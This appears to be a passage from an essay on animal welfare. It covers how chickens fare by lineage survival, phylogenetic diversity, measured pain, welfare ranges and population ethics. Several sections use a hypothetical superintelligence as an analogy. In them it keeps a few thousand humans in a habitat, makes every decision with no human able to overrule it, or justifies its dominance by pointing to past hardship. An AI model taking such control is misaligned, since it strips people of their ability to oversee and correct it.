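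In an invented tree of four species, D split from the ancestor of the other three 50 million years ago, C split from the ancestor of A and B 20 million years ago, and A and B split from each other 5 million years ago. The branches unique to one species are 5 million years long for A, 5 for B, 20 for C and 50 for D. A and B also share a branch of 15, and A, B and C share one of 30. The phylogenetic diversity of all four is 5 + 5 + 20 + 50 + 15 + 30 = 125 million years.

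If A dies out, 120 remain. If both A and B die out, their shared branch is also lost and 100 remain, so half the species still account for 80% of the total. If only D dies out, 75 remain.

Conservationists use such trees to decide which species need help first. The Zoological Society of London's EDGE score (for "evolutionarily distinct and globally endangered") dates from 2007, and Gumbs, Gray and colleagues (2023), in *The EDGE2 protocol*, set out both the original formula and a replacement. The original begins by dividing the length of each branch equally among the living species that descend from it. A species' evolutionary distinctiveness, or ED, is the sum of its shares. For A this is 5 + 15/2 + 30/3 = 22.5. The score then adds a term for danger:

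EDGE = ln(1 + ED) + GE × ln 2

GE runs from 0 for a species of Least Concern on the Red List to 4 for a Critically Endangered one. Each step up has the same effect as doubling 1 + ED.

EDGE2, the replacement, gives Critically Endangered species a 0.97 probability of extinction over 50 years and halves that probability for each less threatened category. A species' distinctiveness is the length of its own branch, plus the length of each shared branch multiplied by the probability that every other species on that branch dies out. Its EDGE2 score is its distinctiveness multiplied by its own probability of extinction, which is the branch length that conservationists could expect to save by making the species safe. If B is Endangered and C is of Least Concern, A's distinctiveness is 5 + 15 × 0.485 + 30 × 0.485 × 0.061, or about 13.2 million years. If A is Critically Endangered, its EDGE2 score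 is 13.2 × 0.97, or about 12.8 million years.

| Species | Red List category | ED | EDGE | EDGE2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Critically Endangered | 22.5 | 5.93 | 12.8 |
| B | Endangered | 22.5 | 5.24 | 10.3 |
| C | Least Concern | 30 | 3.43 | 2.1 |
| D | Vulnerable | 50 | 5.32 | 12.1 |

A high EDGE score means that a species is evolutionarily distinctive and at high risk of extinction, so it measures the urgency of conservation rather than the species' success. Among mammals, Gumbs and colleagues give the highest EDGE2 score, 25 million years, to the mountain pygmy possum, a tiny Australian marsupial. The extinction probabilities used to calculate these scores are partly a convention. Gumbs and colleagues say that researchers have reached little consensus on them and that some values had to be agreed on.

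Phylogenetic diversity does not take population size into account. If all four invented species fell from billions of animals to 300 each, more than 99.9999% of the animals would be gone, but the total would still be 125. Allowing for the risk of extinction changes this only somewhat. Under the Red List's rules, a stable species with 300 adults can be rated as merely Vulnerable, which EDGE2 treats as a 24% chance of extinction. The expected total after 50 years is 96% of 125 if all four species are Least Concern, and 83% if all four are Vulnerable.

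The world's 27 billion chickens add almost nothing by this measure. They belong to the same species as the red junglefowl, and their own branch split from it less than 10,000 years ago. By comparison, Gumbs and colleagues put the aardvark's distinctiveness at 77 million years.

### Extinctions since 1500

As of late 2025, the Red List classed about 165 bird species and just under 90 mammal species as extinct since 1500, or roughly 1.5% of each group. An update that October added the Christmas Island shrew and the slender-billed curlew, a wading bird. Most of the extinct birds lived on islands, where many had no defense against rats, cats and hunters. The count lags behind actual extinctions because assessors wait to declare a species extinct until they have no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died.

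By this measure, about 98% of mammal species have survived five centuries of growing human power. About an eighth of bird species and a quarter of mammal species are now threatened, so the survival rate may fall substantially.

Starting the count in 1500 also makes the record look better than it is, because people had already spread to most of the world's large islands by then. Rob Cooke and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 1,400 bird species, or one in nine, have died out since the Late Pleistocene began around 130,000 years ago. More than half of those species have never been recorded, and the team inferred their existence from gaps in the fossil record. Matt Davis and colleagues (2018) counted more than 300 mammal species lost over roughly the same period, along with 2.5 billion years of branch length. Someone using animals as a reference class for humans under AI could therefore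 start from an extinction rate of 1.5% or 11%, depending on the start date they choose.

Humanity's nearest relatives fared worst. Several other human species were alive 100,000 years ago, and all are now extinct. Climate and small populations may have contributed, so modern humans did not necessarily cause every extinction. Still, a forecaster who thinks close competitors are the best comparison has little reason to be reassured by the survival of most bird species.

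### Whether a lineage has interests

If survival is good for the lineage itself, then the lineage must have interests. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston held that people have duties to species beyond their duties to individual animals. In his view, a species is a form of life that maintains itself through successive generations of members, and extinction is a kind of "superkilling" because it ends births as well as lives. He accepted that protecting a species could require killing individual animals, and in a 1985 essay he defended shooting feral goats on San Clemente Island, off California, to save rare plants the goats were eating.

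Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, argued in 1986 that needs alone do not give us obligations to things without minds, because too many such things have needs. A plant needs water to grow in much the sense that a car needs oil to run, and nobody thinks we owe the car anything. Sober suggested that the value people see in a rare species is closer to the value they see in a work of art, which can be great without the species having a welfare of its own.

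Rolston's defenders can reply that a car's needs come from the purposes of the people who built it, whereas living things had ends of their own before anyone took an interest in them. This reply works fairly well for a single plant, which heals its wounds and turns toward the light, but less well for a species. Natural selection acts mainly on genes and individuals, and no part of a species has the function of preventing its extinction. Members of a species compete with each other and sometimes eat each other's young, and selection can favor traits that make the species more likely to die out.

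Sober seems to have the stronger argument. One can still think extinction is terrible because of what it does to the last animals, to the animals that would have lived later, or to people who care about them. But if a lineage has no interests, benefits to the chicken lineage cannot compensate broilers for their short lives.

### What would count as survival for humans

If a superintelligence kept 5,000 people alive in a closed habitat and the rest of humanity died, the outcome would be a near-complete success by the measure of lineage survival. The species would still exist, and phylogenetic diversity would be unchanged. Most of humanity's genetic variety would survive too. A random group of N breeding people keeps on average 1 − 1/(2N) of a population's heterozygosity, which is 99.99% for 5,000 people. But over a third of the variants present in only one gene copy in 10,000 would be lost.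 As with headcount, the score would be the same however the 5,000 lived.

Measured by branch length, even human extinction would not be a particularly large loss for the tree of life. Humans split from the ancestors of chimpanzees and bonobos roughly 6 or 7 million years ago, so our branch is about that long. The extinction of the aardvark would be more than ten times as bad by this measure. Anyone who finds that absurd must value something about humanity besides its place on the evolutionary tree.

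It is harder to say whether humanity would survive if an AI kept only stored genomes. Conservationists already freeze cells from rare animals. In 2003, researchers used frozen skin cells to clone the bucardo, a Spanish wild goat that had died out three years earlier, but the kid lived only a few minutes. Cloned black-footed ferrets have done better, and the first, born in 2020, came from cells frozen in 1988. Both projects relied on living females of the same or a related species to carry the young. An AI with no living humans would need an artificial substitute, and the children would have no human parents to learn from. Humans would be extinct, at least until the AI revived them, if a lineage requires unbroken reproduction, but they could be considered paused if it consists of genetic information.

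A brain scan detailed enough to run as a program might, by contrast, keep a person's memories, language and habits of thought, but it would carry no genes and have no biological offspring. The technology is a long way off. In 2024 researchers published a map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. People who identify humanity with its minds and culture might accept running scans as survivors, much as some would accept heavily altered descendants. A biologist counting lineages would say the human lineage ended with the last person able to have children.

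## Measuring the welfare of individual animals

How long a lineage lasts doesn't show whether its members enjoyed their lives. Chickens cannot describe their feelings, so researchers infer them from the birds' behavior, their physical problems, and what they choose when given options.

### Behavior, hormones and disease

Caged hens on bare wire often go through the motions of dustbathing, squatting and moving as if tossing dust. The urge to dustbathe evidently persists without dust, but the behavior does not show how much a hen minds having none.

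Giving birds painkillers is a more informative test. A lame broiler might walk badly because its legs are misshapen, not because it is in pain, in which case a painkiller should make no difference. McGeown and colleagues (1999) gave lame broilers carprofen, an anti-inflammatory drug, and the birds completed an obstacle course much faster. Danbury and colleagues (2000) offered birds feed with and without the drug, and lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than sound birds did. In a later trial, carprofen changed some behaviors regardless of the birds' gait, so either birds that walk fairly well are often in pain or the drug also affects behavior in ways unrelated to pain.

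Hormones are harder to interpret. Birds release corticosterone when something frightens them, but also when they mate or exert themselves. A high reading shows that a bird is physiologically aroused, but researchers need other evidence to tell whether the experience is pleasant.

Injury and disease rates need less interpretation. Assessors score a broiler's walk from 0 (normal) to 5 (unable to walk). In a survey of 51,000 birds from 176 British flocks, at an average age of 40 days, about 27.6% walked poorly (a score of 3 or more) and 3.3% could barely walk. Across several European surveys, the share scoring 3 or more ranged from 14% to 50%.

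These figures may be out of date. Pasternack reports in *Selective breeding and chicken welfare* that breeding companies have selected against leg problems since about 1990 and have cut several types of defect to near zero. *Managing health issues in broilers* (2026) adds that a breeding decision takes about four years to affect commercial flocks, so only recent surveys can show how common lameness is now. Still, more than a quarter of the birds in the British survey walked badly, long after that selection began.

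Comparisons between breeds point to fast growth as the main cause. *An analysis of the welfare of fast-growing and slower-growing strains* (2024) finds that fast-growing birds died at roughly 1.7 to 2.2 times the rate of slower-growing ones, and that their gait scores were 0.65 points worse on average. Early slaughter hides some of the damage. Faunalytics' *From Wild Jungle Fowl To Monstrous Broiler Chickens* describes an experiment in which keeping broilers alive until nine weeks instead of five raised mortality sevenfold.

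Death rates can also mislead. PoultryMed's *Why Organic and Free-Range Production Can Harm the Environment?* gives mortality of 2.5% for hens in furnished cages, which have a nest and perches, 7% for free-range hens and 8% for organic ones. A caged hen is safe from foxes and most collisions, but she can survive in very poor health. Higher mortality can also be temporary. A meta-analysis of commercial flocks in 16 countries found that the extra deaths in indoor cage-free systems disappeared as producers gained experience.

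### What hens will work for

In 1965 a British government committee recommended against using fine hexagonal wire for the floors of hen cages, preferring a heavier mesh that looked more comfortable. When Hughes and Black (1973) let hens choose, the hens spent more time on the hexagonal wire.

A preference of this kind may be slight, so researchers measure how hard an animal will work to satisfy it. Cooper and Appleby (2003) made hens push through a weighted door to reach a nest. Forty minutes before laying, a hen would work about as hard for the nest as for food after four hours without any. Twenty minutes before laying, she would work about twice as hard. This is good evidence that the lack of a nest matters to a caged hen, at least for part of most days, and it doesn't rely on a person's impression of the cage.

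Hens' choices also reflect what they are used to. When Marian Dawkins (1977) offered hens a cage or an outdoor run, birds that had lived in cages tended to choose the cage at first, but came to choose the run after some experience of it. Animals may also choose things that harm them later.

Researchers have run few such tests on broilers. *The Better Chicken Commitment*, from the Welfare Footprint Institute, notes that little is known about how hard they would work to forage, perch or dustbathe, and that the institute's researchers know of no study of how much they dislike heat stress. Most of the data on broilers also come from northern Europe, where the law is stricter, and often from farms that agreed to take part.

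### Hours of pain

Lame legs, missing nests and overheated sheds are different kinds of harm, and a farm that reduces one may increase another. The institute compares them by estimating how long each one hurts. Alonso and Schuck-Paim, in *Cumulative Pain* (2022), use "pain" for any unpleasant feeling, including hunger, fear and boredom, and sort it into four levels:

- Annoying pain is unpleasant, but the animal can ignore it most of the time and still plays.
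- Hurtful pain is on the animal's mind most of the time. It still eats and forages, but less than it otherwise would.
- Disabling pain prevents all enjoyment and takes priority over almost everything else.
- Excruciating pain is unbearable even for a few seconds, as when a bird is scalded.

For each harm, the researchers divide the experience into stages, such as the first hours after a fracture and the weeks of healing. They estimate how long each stage lasts and how likely the pain is to be at each level, then multiply by the share of birds affected:

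average hours at a level = share of birds affected × sum over stages of (length of stage × probability of that level)

The probabilities are expert judgments. For a broken keel, the ridge of bone that anchors a hen's wing muscles, Alonso and Schuck-Paim relied partly on an experiment with pigeons. After leg surgery without painkillers, the pigeons perched less and lay on the floor more for two days, and were much less alert on the first day. This behavior fits the definition of disabling pain, so they assigned a high probability of disabling pain to the first days after a fracture. If 30–70% of hens in a barn had a broken keel, the average hen would spend 12–46 hours in disabling pain and 120–790 hours in hurtful pain from the fracture.

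The institute estimates that a fast-growing broiler with a gait score of 3 spends 39.7 hours of its life in disabling pain. In the British survey, 27.6% of birds scored 3 or more and 3.3% scored 4 or 5, so 24.3% scored exactly 3. Multiplying 39.7 by 0.243 gives 9.6 hours for the average broiler. The institute's own figure is 10.1 hours, which implies that about 25% of birds scored 3.

For broilers, the institute mainly compares birds that reach 2.5 kg in 42 days with birds that take 56. Slower growth could in principle make things worse by adding two weeks of suffering. For hens, the institute compares conventional cages with aviaries, which are indoor barns with several levels and no cages. The table shows how much pain each change would prevent over one bird's life, with uncertainty intervals in brackets.

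| Change | Excruciating | Disabling | Hurtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast- to slower-growing broiler | 25 seconds (5 to 45) | 33 hours (13 to 53) | 79 hours (−99 to 260) |
| Caged to cage-free hen | almost none | 275 hours (180 to 370) | 2,313 hours (1,200 to 3,400) |

Slower-growing broilers have about 66% less disabling pain and 24% less hurtful pain, although the interval for hurtful pain includes an increase. Their annoying pain is slightly higher, which Our World in Data attributes to their longer lives. Cage-free hens have 63% less disabling pain and 57% less hurtful pain than caged hens, according to Our World in Data's *Do better cages or cage-free environments really improve the lives of hens?* Both groups average about three minutes of excruciating pain, mostly from infections and from fractures during transport.

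An average for broilers can differ greatly from what an individual bird experiences. Adding up the institute's estimates for each harm gives about 51 hours of disabling pain for a fast-growing bird. Lameness accounts for about 25 of them, heat stress for 7, and heart and lung disease for 6. Most of the rest, about 14 hours, is hunger that the bird itself never feels. Farmers underfeed the parents of fast-growing broilers because they would otherwise become too obese to breed well. The institute estimates that each breeding hen spends about 2,000 hours in disabling hunger, and it divides those hours among her offspring. Averages also hide the worst cases. A bird that dies of ascites, a form of heart failure, spends nearly 40 minutes in excruciating pain, whereas the average for all fast-growing broilers is about half a minute.

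The hours also don't measure what share of a life is painful, because the method counts simultaneous pains separately. When a hen has a broken keel and no nest, it counts the same hour once for each. The estimates for a caged hen add up to around 11,000 hours of pain at all levels over the laying phase, about twice the time she is awake.

In Rethink Priorities' *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework*, an outside check on the method, three poultry scientists redid four of the institute's estimates from the same references without seeing its answers. Their ranges overlapped poorly, which suggests that the scientists were too sure of their figures. The institute's estimates were usually lower than theirs, so it doesn't seem to exaggerate pain in general. However, one of the low estimates was for heat stress in slower-growing broilers, the birds the institute recommends, and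 underestimating their pain would make switching to them look better than it is. Four estimates are too few to tell whether this reflects a bias.

The ranking of reforms also depends on how the levels of pain compare, and the Welfare Footprint Institute reports them separately because it lacks evidence for how to weigh one against another. In one example, its researchers compare birds scalded alive at slaughter with the lamest birds on the farm. Excruciating pain would have to be about 13,000 times as bad as disabling pain before better stunning took priority over preventing lameness. Some people would accept a ratio that high, since they would endure almost anything to avoid a minute of torture.

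The case for slower growth and against cages looks strong, because the estimated hours in pain agree with the injury rates and the choice tests. The exact numbers are much less certain. A fuller study, the Welfare Footprint Institute's forthcoming *The Welfare Footprint of the Egg*, will include more than 60 contributing scientists and 140 kinds of experience, and will cover breeding birds and male chicks as well as hens.

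### Comparing chickens with other species

An hour of disabling pain might be worse for a human than for a chicken, or the reverse. A species' welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states its members can experience. If the human range is 100 units and the chicken range is 10, a chicken's worst experiences are much milder than a human's.

Rethink Priorities, a think tank, made the best-known estimates. Its researchers assumed hedonism, and that equal amounts of welfare matter equally whoever has them. They searched the scientific literature on 11 farmed species for more than 90 traits that might go with more intense feelings, such as parental care and the ability to unlearn a rule when the rewards change. Chickens have quite a few such traits. Faunalytics' *Chicken Ethology* summarizes evidence that they keep track of hidden objects, anticipate events and can pass up a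 small reward to get a larger one later.

The team recorded each trait as present, absent or unknown and combined the results in several models. It adjusted for the chance that a species feels nothing and for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than others.

The middle estimate for chickens is 0.332 of the human range, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.869. The middle estimates for pigs and shrimp are 0.515 and 0.031. *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024), edited by the project's leader, Bob Fischer, gives revised estimates, including a higher figure of 0.08 for shrimp.

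The figure of 0.332 for chickens concerns the intensity of welfare at a single moment, so it does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. Because lives differ in length, a broiler that lives six weeks would have about 1/2,000 the lifetime capacity for welfare of a human who lives to 80.

Many critics doubt that the traits have much to do with intensity. An animal that learns quickly could feel pain faintly, and a slow learner might need stronger pain to learn at all. Rethink Priorities grants that some of its traits are doubtful and that it has no independent way to check the results. It also finds its higher score for bees than for salmon implausible, but left it unchanged because any correction would have been arbitrary.

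Others would rely more on neuron counts. A chicken has roughly 220 million neurons and a human about 86 billion, so a chicken's welfare range would be about 0.003, more than a hundred times lower than the middle estimate. Rethink Priorities gives neuron counts some weight but doubts that they reflect how strongly an animal feels. Rejecting hedonism makes less difference. The team thinks it might lower the animal estimates by about two-thirds.

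The interval seems more informative than the middle estimate. Its upper end is over 400 times its lower end, and Rethink Priorities calls its numbers placeholders. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of animal welfare work, said in 2023 that it used lower figures. Comparing a caged hen with a cage-free one doesn't require a welfare range, because the range is the same for both.

### The zero point

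A welfare range does not specify the zero point, the level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the animal living it. A range of 10 units could run from −5 to 5, or from −9 to 1. The claim that broilers would be better off never having lived means that their lives fall below the zero point.

Finding the zero point is harder than telling which of two lives is better, because nobody can offer a chicken the option of not existing. A hen's struggle to escape a predator is weak evidence that she values her life, since natural selection would favor a fear of predators even in miserable animals. Pain estimates are not enough either, because pleasure might outweigh the pain. The Welfare Footprint Institute's *Welfare Footprint Framework* defines welfare as all the good and bad feelings over a period, but the chicken results cover only the bad ones. Alonso and Schuck-Paim point out that nobody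 knows how much pleasure would make up for an hour of torture.

Rough arithmetic shows how much the verdict on a broiler's life depends on the weights given to its good hours and its pains. A fast-growing broiler is awake for about 710 hours in its six weeks. Leaving out its mother's hunger, the institute's figures imply about 37 hours of disabling pain and 300 of hurtful pain, which leaves about 370 other hours if the pains never overlap. Suppose each of those hours is as good as an hour of hurtful pain is bad. The good hours then exceed the hurtful ones by about 70, so the bird's life is worth living only if disabling pain is less than about twice as bad as hurtful pain, which few people would believe. For a slower-growing bird, the same assumptions put the threshold at nearly 30 times. If the good hours are only half as good, the fast-growing bird's life is bad no matter how much worse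 disabling pain is than hurtful pain.

The agricultural economists F. Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk tried to rate the welfare of farm animals directly in *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011). Norwood scored the animals' lives from −10 to 10, where a negative score means that the animal would be better off dead. William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* (2015) reports scores of 6 for beef cattle, 4 for dairy cows, an average of −1 for broilers, and −5 for pigs and caged hens. Norwood knows farms well, but the scores are one person's judgment, and a slightly more favorable view of broilers' lives would make their score positive.

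In 2009 the Farm Animal Welfare Council, then the UK government's advisory body, used the zero point to set a standard. It distinguished a life not worth living, a life worth living and a good life, and recommended that every farm animal should have at least a life worth living, from the animal's own point of view and over its whole lifetime. This gives inspectors a goal beyond preventing cruelty. But the council gave no way to measure whether a life is worth living, so a farmer and a campaigner can both accept the standard and disagree about whether a given shed meets it.

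The threshold for a life worth living may also be lower for lives that have already begun. An animal with a mediocre life might have reason to go on living, although a breeder would have had no reason to create it. The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. If he is right, even the happiest pet would have been better off never existing.

### Wild lives as a baseline

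People who say that domestication was bad for chickens are often comparing them with wild birds rather than with never having existed. If life in the wild is mostly suffering, that comparison makes farming look less bad.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995) that animals' suffering probably outweighs their enjoyment. Most animals produce far more young than can survive, so most of those born starve, freeze or get eaten before they breed. If success feels good and failure feels bad, the many failures should produce more suffering than the few successes produce enjoyment. Ng supported the argument with a model in which feelings evolved as incentives but are limited because strong feelings take energy.

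Zach Groff and Ng (2019) found an error in that model. The corrected model no longer shows that suffering predominates, and leaves open whether suffering or enjoyment does. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose nine animals in ten fail. The gap between how success and failure feel motivates an animal, and selection favors producing that gap with the fewest resources. Creating the gap through suffering uses more resources than creating it through enjoyment, because nine animals in ten would feel the suffering and only one would feel the enjoyment. Selection should therefore make success feel more intense than failure.

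How much more intense depends on how quickly the energy cost rises with the strength of a feeling. If p is the share that fail and the cost rises with the square of intensity, the cheapest arrangement is:

enjoyment per success ÷ suffering per failure = p ÷ (1 − p) = 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9

One animal then enjoys 9 units while nine animals suffer 1 unit each, so the totals are equal. If the cost rises with the cube, the ratio of the one animal's enjoyment to each other animal's suffering is the square root of 9, which gives 9 units of total suffering and 3 of enjoyment. If the cost rises more slowly than the square, total enjoyment exceeds total suffering. Nobody has measured this cost in any animal.

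Heather Browning and Walter Veit make a more hopeful case in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023). They argue that counting early deaths exaggerates the suffering, because many young animals die quickly or before they can feel anything. Survivors spend most of their time on activities such as foraging, resting and exploring, which may well be pleasant. Browning and Veit don't claim to have shown that wild lives are good. They argue that until scientists measure welfare in the wild, both sides are relying mostly on intuition, and this seems right.

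For chickens, the comparison also depends on whether the wild bird is an adult or a typical hatchling. A red junglefowl hen lays around a dozen eggs a year, so in a stable population most of her young die early, and many probably don't reach the age at which broilers are slaughtered. A broiler seems to have lost a great deal compared with an adult junglefowl, but a typical junglefowl hatchling never reaches adulthood. A broiler survives better than that hatchling, and may or may not suffer less.

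### Humans under AI, by average welfare

Human welfare is much easier to measure than a chicken's because researchers can ask people how their lives are going. Suppose that in a century people live to 120 and report that they are healthy, rarely in pain, fond of their friends and pleased with how they spend their days. A superintelligence makes all the important decisions, and nobody can overrule it. Measured by average welfare, this would be a very good outcome, probably far better than life has been for most people in history.

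Comfortable dependence scores very well on hedonist accounts of welfare. It also scores well on preference accounts, unless many people want to run their own affairs, but it scores lower on objective-list accounts if the list includes freedom or achievement. Zoo studies suggest that some animals benefit from having control over their surroundings, so dependence could also lower welfare by making people feel worse. Even so, most versions of the measure would rank comfortable dependence above a free but poor and violent world.

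Choosing a baseline for human welfare is as hard as choosing one for chickens. An AI that dominated humans could point out that they were better off than medieval peasants, much as a farmer can point out that wild chicks live short lives. But medieval peasants would be a poor baseline if people could have had the same medicine and wealth while staying in charge.

Welfare ranges could also count against humans, much as they now count against shrimp. If AI systems turned out to have feelings a thousand times as intense as ours, anyone who counts equal amounts of welfare equally would have to rank a moderate benefit to one such system above the whole happiness of many people.

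## Adding up welfare across a population

If we knew the welfare of every chicken, we would have a list of 27 billion numbers, some positive and some negative. We would still have to choose a rule for combining them to say how the species is doing. If the worse-off half of all chickens had never hatched, average welfare would be higher, but total welfare would be lower if those lives were worth living.

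Population ethics is the branch of philosophy that studies rules for adding up welfare across a population. Most of its literature is about people, but the same arithmetic works for any animal whose life can go well or badly. The rules usually give the same result for a fixed group. If a farmer improves the lives of the same thousand hens, that is a gain under nearly every rule. The results differ when a choice changes how many animals exist, as most breeding decisions do.

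### Three flocks

An invented example shows how far apart the rules can be:

- The wild flock has 1,000 birds. Over its life, each bird has 14 units of enjoyment and 4 of suffering, so its net welfare is 10.
- The milder farm has a million birds. Each has 10 units of enjoyment and 9 of suffering, for a net welfare of 1.
- The harsher farm is the same farm with worse ventilation. Each bird's suffering rises to 11, so its net welfare is −1.

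Let N be the number of birds and Q their average net welfare. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, give these formulas for three of the main rules:

total view: value = N × Q

average view: value = Q

critical-level view: value = N × (Q − c)

The critical level, c, is the welfare a life must exceed before adding it makes the world better. The example sets c at 2.

Other rules treat suffering as more important than enjoyment. If E is the average bird's enjoyment and S its suffering, a rule can multiply suffering by a weight, w, or ignore enjoyment altogether:

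extra weight on suffering: value = N × (E − w × S)

suffering only: value = −N × S

| Rule | Wild flock | Milder farm | Harsher farm | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | −1,000,000 | milder farm, wild flock, no birds, harsher farm |
| Average | 10 | 1 | −1 | wild flock, milder farm, harsher farm |
| Critical level of 2 | 8,000 | −1,000,000 | −3,000,000 | wild flock, no birds, milder farm, harsher farm |
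| Suffering counts double | 6,000 | −8,000,000 | −12,000,000 | wild flock, no birds, milder farm, harsher farm |
| Suffering only | −4,000 | −9,000,000 | −11,000,000 | no birds, wild flock, milder farm, harsher farm |

Having no birds scores zero on every rule except the average view, which has nothing to average.

On the total view, the milder farm is a hundred times as good as the wild flock, but lowering welfare by two units per bird moves the farm from best to worst. Using the total view therefore requires knowing whether farmed lives have positive or negative welfare, and nobody knows this with much confidence for broilers. The other four rules rank the wild flock above the farm in either case.

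The milder farm's lead over the wild flock also depends on giving suffering and enjoyment nearly equal weight. If suffering counts 12% more than enjoyment, the farm's score is negative. If it counts more than 3.5 times as much, the wild flock's score is negative too.

The wild flock scores well partly because the example leaves out chicks that die young. Suppose that for each of the 1,000 birds, nine others hatch and die within days, each with a net welfare of −1. The flock's total welfare falls from 10,000 to 1,000 and its average from 10 to 0.1, so the milder farm now ranks above the wild flock by average welfare too.

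### Lives that nobody would have missed

All of these rules score an outcome without regard to who exists in it. On person-affecting views, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. Creating a happy hen does not benefit her, because if she had never existed, no hen would have missed out. The philosopher Jan Narveson described this attitude as being in favor of making people happy but "neutral about making happy people".

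If no birds exist yet, the simplest person-affecting view gives no reason to create either the wild flock or the milder farm. It also gives no reason to avoid creating the harsher farm, since its birds would not otherwise exist. Most people find that unacceptable, so defenders usually add an asymmetry, under which creating a bad life is bad but creating a good life is not good. The wild flock, the milder farm and having no birds then tie, and the harsher farm ranks last.

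The verdict changes if the wild flock already exists and a farmer wants to kill it to make room for the milder farm. The wild birds' loss then counts in full, but the million new lives are not counted. On the total view, the swap is a gain of 990,000 units.

The simple version of the asymmetry, which counts bad lives against a world but doesn't count good lives in its favor, has implications that are hard to accept. Chappell and colleagues describe a world in which almost everyone has an excellent life but a few people have a rare disease that makes their lives not worth living. The simple version implies that an empty world would be better. It also implies that creating people with wonderful lives is no better than creating the same number with mediocre ones.

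### The logic of the larder

The essayist Leslie Stephen wrote in 1896 that "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon." He reasoned that if nobody ate pork, there would be no pigs. The vegetarian campaigner Henry Salt replied that year with *The Philosopher and the Pig*, in which an imaginary pig tells the philosopher that nobody consulted it about being born and that it never agreed to be butchered in exchange for its life. Salt later named Stephen's argument "the logic of the larder" in *The Humanities of Diet* (1914).

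Salt's *A Metaphysic of the Larder* (1923) objects that we can call an existing life happy or unhappy but can say nothing about non-existence, so comparing the two makes no sense. It also objects that the argument would justify almost anything. In an 1883 parliamentary debate on pigeon shooting, Sir Herbert Maxwell argued that a pigeon would rather live and be shot at than not live at all. W. E. Forster answered that Parliament had to consider a pigeon that existed, not one that did not yet exist.

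The objection about non-existence is risky for Salt, because if nobody can compare a life with never having lived, it is hard to explain what is wrong with breeding a pig for a life of agony. Delon (2016), in *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*, notes that person-affecting views generally have this difficulty. The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare thought the comparison made sense, since happy people are glad to exist. He said he would choose the life of a trout on a small English fish farm over that of almost any wild fish, and over never existing.

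Forster's reply is stronger because it works even if existence is a benefit. Parents who give a child a happy life don't gain the right to kill it at twenty. At most, Stephen's argument shows that a world with contented pigs is better than one without pigs, which doesn't settle whether anyone may kill a particular pig.

### Replacing one animal with another

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), the philosopher Peter Singer agreed with Salt. Delon recounts that Derek Parfit's work on future people changed Singer's mind. In *Taking Life*, a chapter of *Practical Ethics*, Singer (2011) retells the case that mattered most. A pregnant woman can take a harmless pill to prevent a disability in her child. Another woman, not yet pregnant, can avoid having a child with the same disability by waiting three months to conceive. If neither does so, both seem to have done equally wrong. But the second woman's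 child has no complaint, because waiting would have produced a different child. Explaining why she should have waited seems to require counting the interests of a child who never existed.

If possible lives count, an animal might be replaceable, meaning that killing it painlessly does no net harm if another animal with an equally good life takes its place. Suppose a hen gains 2 units of welfare a year and would live for eight years. A farmer could let her live out her life or raise four hens in succession, killing each at two, and the total welfare would be 16 units either way.

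| Rule | One hen for eight years | Four hens for two years each |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 16 | 16 |
| Average per life | 16 | 4 |
| Critical level of 2 | 14 | 8 |

Replacing the hen is as good as letting her live only on the total view. A positive critical level makes replacement worse because it is subtracted again for each new life. On a person-affecting view, killing the original hen deprives her of 12 units of welfare, and her successors' welfare does not make up for that loss. The claim that hens are replaceable therefore depends on the total view, as well as on the hens being happy and the killing painless.

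The argument doesn't support factory farming, because the animals' lives seem to be a burden to them. Singer sees awkward implications even when the argument's conditions hold. If creating happy lives is good in itself, it might be best to replace nearly all humans with a far larger number of small, happy animals. And if chickens are replaceable, so are humans with similar mental abilities. Singer imagines parents ordering clones of their children, engineered never to develop beyond infancy, who live happily until surgeons kill them for their organs.

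In that chapter, Singer tries to protect individuals who are aware of themselves over time and want to go on living. Killing them frustrates a wish that a replacement cannot satisfy. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why a new individual's satisfied wishes could not make up for the frustrated one. Singer replied that creating a wish is like entering a debit in a ledger, which satisfying the wish only cancels. For example, people don't make themselves thirsty just because they have water to drink.

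The ledger has a serious problem of its own, because it implies that it would have been better if nobody had ever been born. Everyone dies with some wishes unsatisfied, so even a wonderful life would leave a small debit. Singer avoids this conclusion by adding a second kind of value that does not depend on anyone's wishes, but he admits that it isn't clear how to trade the two off. According to Delon, Singer has since adopted hedonism, on which people are replaceable too, at least in principle.

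It is also unclear which animals lack wishes about the future. The philosopher Lori Gruen, commenting on the chapter, pointed out that a cow walking toward greener grass wants something she can get only by staying alive. Singer agreed in his reply (National Humanities Center, 2011) that the line is not clear-cut. Chickens can wait for a larger reward, so they may well fall on the protected side of that line, at least over short periods.

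### A duty to eat meat

The philosopher Nick Zangwill goes further than Stephen. In *Our Moral Duty to Eat Meat* (2021), he argues that people have a duty to eat animals where a long-standing practice of eating them has given those animals good lives. His main example is the sheep of New Zealand. The duty comes from a shared history of benefit, much as adult children owe care to the parents who raised them. It does not require anyone to maximize the number of happy sheep, so the argument does not depend on the total view.

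Zangwill imagines an animal that gains the ability to reason and speak for an hour and uses it to protest against its slaughter. He would call the animal a free rider, because it has enjoyed a life that exists only through the practice it now wants to escape. But a free rider chooses to accept a benefit, and the animal had no choice. Palmer raised the same objection to the idea of a domestication contract.

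Other critics attack the idea that creating an animal benefits it. In *Whatever It Is We Owe to Animals, It's Not to Eat*, Adrian Kreutz questions whether merely possible lives have any moral weight, and rejects Zangwill's conclusion. Jeff McMahan had argued in 2008 that an animal has no interest in coming into existence, and that once it exists, its origins do not justify killing it. Zangwill answers that a happy sheep's existence can simply be good, without being good *for* anyone. That is a respectable view about value, but it weakens his talk of a debt, because it is hard to see what the sheep has to repay if coming into existence was not good for it.

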